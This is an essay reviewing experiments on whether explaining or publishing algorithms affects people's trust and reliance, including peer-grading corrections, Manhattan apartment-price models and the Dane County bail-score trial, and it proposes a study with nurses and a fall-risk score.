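Kizilcec's interest in the subject began with a university class in which some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. The students calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical correction, then got upset again when they saw their original and corrected grades. Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?* (2016), tested this on 103 people taking an online course, who graded one another's essays. An algorithm corrected the grades for harsh and careless graders. One group saw only the final grade. Another also read a short description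 of the correction, and a third got the description plus the individual grades before and after it. They then answered four questions about how well they understood the process and how fair and accurate it was, which Kizilcec averaged into a trust score from 0 to 6:

| What learners saw | Trust, grade lower than expected | Trust, grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
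| Grade and description | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, description and individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Kizilcec concluded that designers should reveal neither too little nor too much. But each cell of the table contains only about 17 people, so chance would typically shift the difference between two cells by about 0.4. The rise from 3.02 to 3.72 could be due to chance, and the fall to 2.77 is somewhat less likely to be.

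The description is also a strange example of openness. Learners read that the correction used "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades." Few of them can have known what that meant, and none could have used it to check a grade. If it raised trust, that was probably because they took it to mean that somebody had dealt with the harsh graders.

Later research gives less reason to fear that too much detail destroys trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between an AI system's explainability and its users' trust. They conclude that explanations help but aren't the main source of trust. The average could still hide some systems where too much detail reduced trust.

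Governments often choose between publishing an algorithm and explaining its decisions. Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) tested both, using an invented visa refusal and an invented suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision raised trust more than giving access to the algorithm did, and some of the extra trust extended to the official who made the decision. The effects weren't consistent across the two cases. On this evidence, the French tax authority would have gained little public trust by releasing its code.

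*A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) confirmed that explanations raise trust, but found that access to the algorithm matters too. FORRT's public record of replication attempts lists the outcome as mixed. The case for explaining decisions is therefore fairly good, but the value of publishing the algorithm is still in doubt.

The content of an explanation may matter little for trust. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, built a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give citizens recommendations. In the first of two experiments, 717 people saw an explanation of the procedure, an explanation of the reasons, both, or neither. Any explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The paper suggests that people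 may be responding to the government's visible effort to explain. This would help an agency that wants to be believed, but it is worrying because a bad recommendation could presumably gain trust in the same way.

### When people have to choose accuracy or readability

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies, with 2,475 people, on how much people care about understanding AI models. In one, a representative sample of Americans rated how important it was that people could understand the system in each of twenty uses of AI, from parole reviews to sorting photographs. The average rating was 3.70 on a scale from 1 to 5, and high-stakes uses scored about 1.5 points higher than low-stakes ones. A British sample gave almost identical answers.

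Nussberger and colleagues then asked participants to choose by moving a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, participants favored accuracy. They favored it slightly more when the stakes were high or the AI was distributing something scarce, although these were the cases where they had cared most about explanations. The preference wasn't strong; in the largest study, with 1,344 people, the average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle of the slider.

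This result hardly bears on London's dispute with Rudin, though he could cite it in favor of accurate black boxes. One end of the slider was an AI with no accuracy, which would be useless however well people understood it. A hospital with tabular data is more likely to be choosing between models with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.92. Nussberger and colleagues add that their definition of accuracy stressed mistakes, which may have made accuracy look more attractive.

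People who have longer to think seem to distinguish between uses. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two British citizens' juries, each with 18 people who spent five days comparing three AI systems in four situations. The jurors preferred accuracy in the two medical situations. In the other two, they valued explanations as much as accuracy or more, partly because explanations would help people learn and do better. Their views therefore don't support a single rule for hospitals and other institutions.

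### Guessing the price of an apartment

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on how people use a model, which surveys can't show. The 3,800 participants, recruited online, used a model to estimate the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side.

The simpler version of the model used two features. It multiplied the number of bathrooms by $350,000, added $1,000 per square foot, and subtracted $260,000. The other version used those two and six more, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the numbers in the formula (a clear model), while others saw only which features the model used and what price it gave (an opaque model). Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the test used apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded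 price, with one exception near the end. Any difference in behavior therefore came from how the experimenters presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including about 250 with no model at all. After practicing on ten apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict for each of twelve new ones, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price. The averages for the first ten, which were ordinary apartments, were:

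| | Clear, 2 features | Clear, 8 features | Opaque, 2 features | Opaque, 8 features | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 | none |
| Gap between own estimate and the model's | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 | none |
| Error in own estimate of the price | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 | $331,000 |

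The clear two-feature model was by far the easiest to predict, while the clear eight-feature model was the hardest, even though participants could see every number in it. This casts doubt on the claim that an additive model with 56 terms is readable.

Being able to predict the model didn't make people follow it more closely. Those with the clear two-feature model strayed from its predictions about as far as those with the opaque eight-feature model, although following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. People with the clear model reported more confidence in it, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but this difference was too small to confirm in the next experiment.

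### The apartment with three bathrooms

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a large mistake. One was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000, or about $1.5 million. That is far too much, because hardly anyone would pay $350,000 for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment. Participants with a clear model could see the $350,000 figure on the screen, yet they stayed closer to the model's price than participants with an opaque one.

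The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the models also overpriced. People without a model estimated its price best, people with an opaque model did worse, and people with a clear model did worst.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues checked whether New York's unusual prices had caused these results by dividing all the prices by ten and repeating the experiment with 750 new people. The main results were the same. A clear two-feature model was easier to predict, but people didn't follow it more closely, and people shown clear models were worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment.

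In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw a model, then had a chance to revise. This allowed the team to calculate the *weight of advice*:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone first says $800,000, the model predicts $1 million, and she changes her estimate to $900,000, the weight is 0.5. Clarity made no significant difference to this measure either, and people gave an opaque model the same weight when it was labeled "Human Expert." But this time people with clear models were no worse at correcting the mistakes.

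Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. One is *information overload*. People looking at a formula may pay less attention to the apartment, while people who have already priced it themselves have had to look at it. The other is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay near a number you have just seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their own estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still in view. People who understood the formula guessed that the model would predict a high price, as it did, and their own estimates may have stayed near that figure. People with an opaque model expected it to allow for the odd layout, so they guessed that it would predict a lower price.

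The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, removed the guessing step. It also added a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. People with the clear model still corrected its mistakes less than people with the opaque one, so anchoring on their own guesses can't be the whole explanation. Half the participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual number of bedrooms and bathrooms. With this message, people corrected both models more, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

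This fits the overload account, but two numbers and a constant are not much information to process. A formula might also make a price look justified, so that people stop questioning it. The effect of the message doesn't show which explanation is right, because the message also included an instruction to account for the unusual layout in their estimates. Either way, a simple remedy is for the program to warn users about unusual cases, or to ask for their own judgment before showing them a prediction.

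The more recent *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that explanation interfaces improved people's understanding and raised their trust, but also made them follow the AI more often when it was wrong. People who trusted the AI more were better at accepting its good advice and worse at rejecting its bad advice, and the two effects canceled out. Actual understanding of the features, which the experimenters measured separately, had a better balance of good and bad effects. The clear formula for New York apartments did not change how much people relied on the model when the apartments were ordinary, while these newer explanations increased reliance. Neither made people reliably better at telling good outputs from bad ones.

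### A points score in front of a judge

Professionals might use an open model better than people recruited online, although heat maps did little to protect hospital clinicians from a biased model. The best test of a published score in real decisions comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a bail judge chooses between releasing a defendant on a signed promise to return to court and setting cash bail.

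The Public Safety Assessment is a learned points score with published factors, which include past convictions, missed court dates and age, but not race or sex. It rates the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. A second step turns these ratings into a recommendation. According to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), the scores work the same way everywhere, but local courts, prosecutors and public defenders choose the recommendation for each combination of scores.

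*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial as the first of its kind in a real court. Clerks calculated the scores for every case, but gave the judge a printout of them only if the case number was even. The printout also included the recommendation and the person's age and criminal history. The trial assigned cases for 30 months from 2017. The results below come from its first 12 months and cover 1,891 people.

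| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 943 | 948 |
| Released on a signature | 705 | 705 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 659 (70%) | 716 (76%) |
| Released although the score recommended bail | 195 | 162 |
| Bail although the score recommended release | 89 | 70 |

The judge released almost exactly the same share of people with and without the score. But the score had some influence, because the judge's decisions matched its recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge could see it.

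In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) tested whether the decisions got better. No record shows which demands for bail were needless, a problem Jung and colleagues also faced, so they compared the cases with even and odd numbers. Splitting cases this way makes the two groups alike, so the share of people who would return if released should be the same in both. If showing the score led to more releases of people who did return, it must also have led to fewer needless demands for bail.

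With the score withheld, 487 of the released people came to court and 218 didn't. With the score shown, the numbers were 484 and 221. The judge's overall error rate rose by about 0.8 percentage points. By the same calculation, it fell by 1.7 points for new crimes and rose by 2.0 for violent ones. Chance would typically shift each of these figures by between 2.5 and 4 points, so the score made no detectable difference. But with a sample this size, it could have improved decisions by several points undetected.

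Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that if the court had always followed the recommendations, it would have made more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime than the judge did, mainly by demanding bail from people who would have caused no trouble. The judge was therefore right to override the score fairly often, whereas the people pricing ordinary apartments would have done better to follow their model. The right amount of reliance depends on the setting. The mistakes may also come from the local recommendations rather than the points, in which case Dane County could correct them by changing a table that anyone can read.

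### Women, men and the same score

The score may have affected women and men differently, although sex isn't one of its inputs. With the score, the judge's release rate rose from 79 to 84 percent for women and fell from 74 to 72 percent for men. Only 400 of the cases involved women, so the increase for women could easily be due to chance.

Imai and colleagues estimated how risky each person was. They found some evidence that the score made the judge more lenient toward women whatever their risk, and stricter toward men who were likely to commit a violent crime. The score seems to have widened an existing gap between the sexes. They found no clear effect on the gap between white and non-white men, which went from 4.5 points to 3.3 in the raw release figures. An audit of the score alone would have missed any such effect, because it arises from how the judge responds to the score.

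The trial compared a published score with no score, not with a secret one, so it can't show whether being able to read the factors changed how the judge used them. It does show that a readable score printed with its supporting facts doesn't automatically lead to better decisions.

### Who gets to look

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from the model's $350,000 weight on bathrooms that extra bathrooms would inflate its price estimates, so they invented apartments with too many, including the three-bathroom one. Seeing the same weight apparently made participants less likely to notice the model's errors.

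The researchers had plenty of time and were looking for faults, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. An auditor, a journalist or a fall-prevention team is in the researchers' position, but a nurse starting a shift is more like the participants. Training alone may not remove the difference. Kliegr and colleagues note that even psychologists who know statistics tend to ignore sample size when they judge evidence.

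CK, whom a phone company refused because of an automated credit check, needed a reason she could dispute more than she needed the full formula. The Dane County trial can't show how openness affects the people a model is used to judge. Its design assumes that arrested people's behavior doesn't depend on whether the judge has seen a score, and Imai and colleagues think many of them wouldn't know whether the judge had. A defendant who did know, and could read how many points each missed court date had added to his score, might think the hearing fairer or might be angrier about it.

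Most citizens will never read published code, but they might trust it more if they believe a competent person outside the government has read it. That belief probably depends on the country and the agency, which may explain why access to the algorithm mattered in one study of government decisions and had little effect in the other.

### Openness as a check on officials

Defenders of openness can reply that its purpose is to hold officials accountable, whether or not it earns trust. During the Covid-19 pandemic, one hospital's vaccine plan put administrators ahead of frontline health workers, and the officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm." Nussberger and colleagues point out that the algorithm was a fairly simple formula written by hand. If the formula had been public from the start, that excuse would have been hard to make.

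On this view, a rise in trust isn't in itself a good sign, because people who can see how a biased model works ought to trust it less. Atf and Lewis make a related point when they ask designers to aim for systems that deserve trust, not just systems that get it. An agency could raise its trust ratings with the kind of vague explanation that Kizilcec's learners read. A better measure of openness is whether it widens the gap between people's trust in good models and their trust in bad ones, which a study of a single system can't measure.

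I think this reply succeeds, but it supports a narrower claim than many advocates make. It justifies publishing the logic so that auditors, courts and opponents can use it, but not telling a hospital that its nurses will make better decisions because they can read the score. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that readability might still improve decisions if people are more willing to adopt a simple model and it helps them as much as a complicated one would, because more people would then benefit. The study didn't test whether people are more willing to adopt a simple model.

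### Testing reliance with nurses

An experiment with a fall-risk score could test whether openness helps the people who use a model. Nurses would read records of past patients with known outcomes and judge each patient's risk before seeing the score's prediction. Some nurses would then see only the prediction, some would also see every item and its points, and some would see the points plus a warning when a patient was unlike those in the training data. The predictions would be the same for every group, as in the apartment experiments.

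The researchers should assign whole groups of nurses to one version rather than show the same nurse different versions for different patients. In a small pilot for the third apartment experiment, people with the clear two-feature model began making first estimates close to its predictions before seeing those predictions, presumably because they remembered the formula. A judge who sees a points score in half of her cases could likewise start using it in the other half, which would make the score's effect look smaller than it is. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used simulated judges and the Dane County data to study how such design choices can change a trial's measured effect.

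A study could test whether openness improves reliance by measuring how often a nurse who was wrong changes her mind when the score is right, and how often a nurse who was right keeps her judgment when the score is wrong. Openness improves reliance if it raises one of these rates without lowering the other. If 40 percent of nurses kept a correct judgment when the score was wrong without seeing the points, and 55 percent did so after seeing them, about 175 nurses per version would usually be enough to detect the difference.

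The researchers should also give some nurses a seriously faulty version of the score, such as one that subtracts points for a recent fall, and ask every nurse how much they trust the version they were given. Nurses who can see the points should trust the faulty version less than the sound one. If they trust both equally, the hospital should still publish the points for auditors, but it would do better to show the warnings on the ward.
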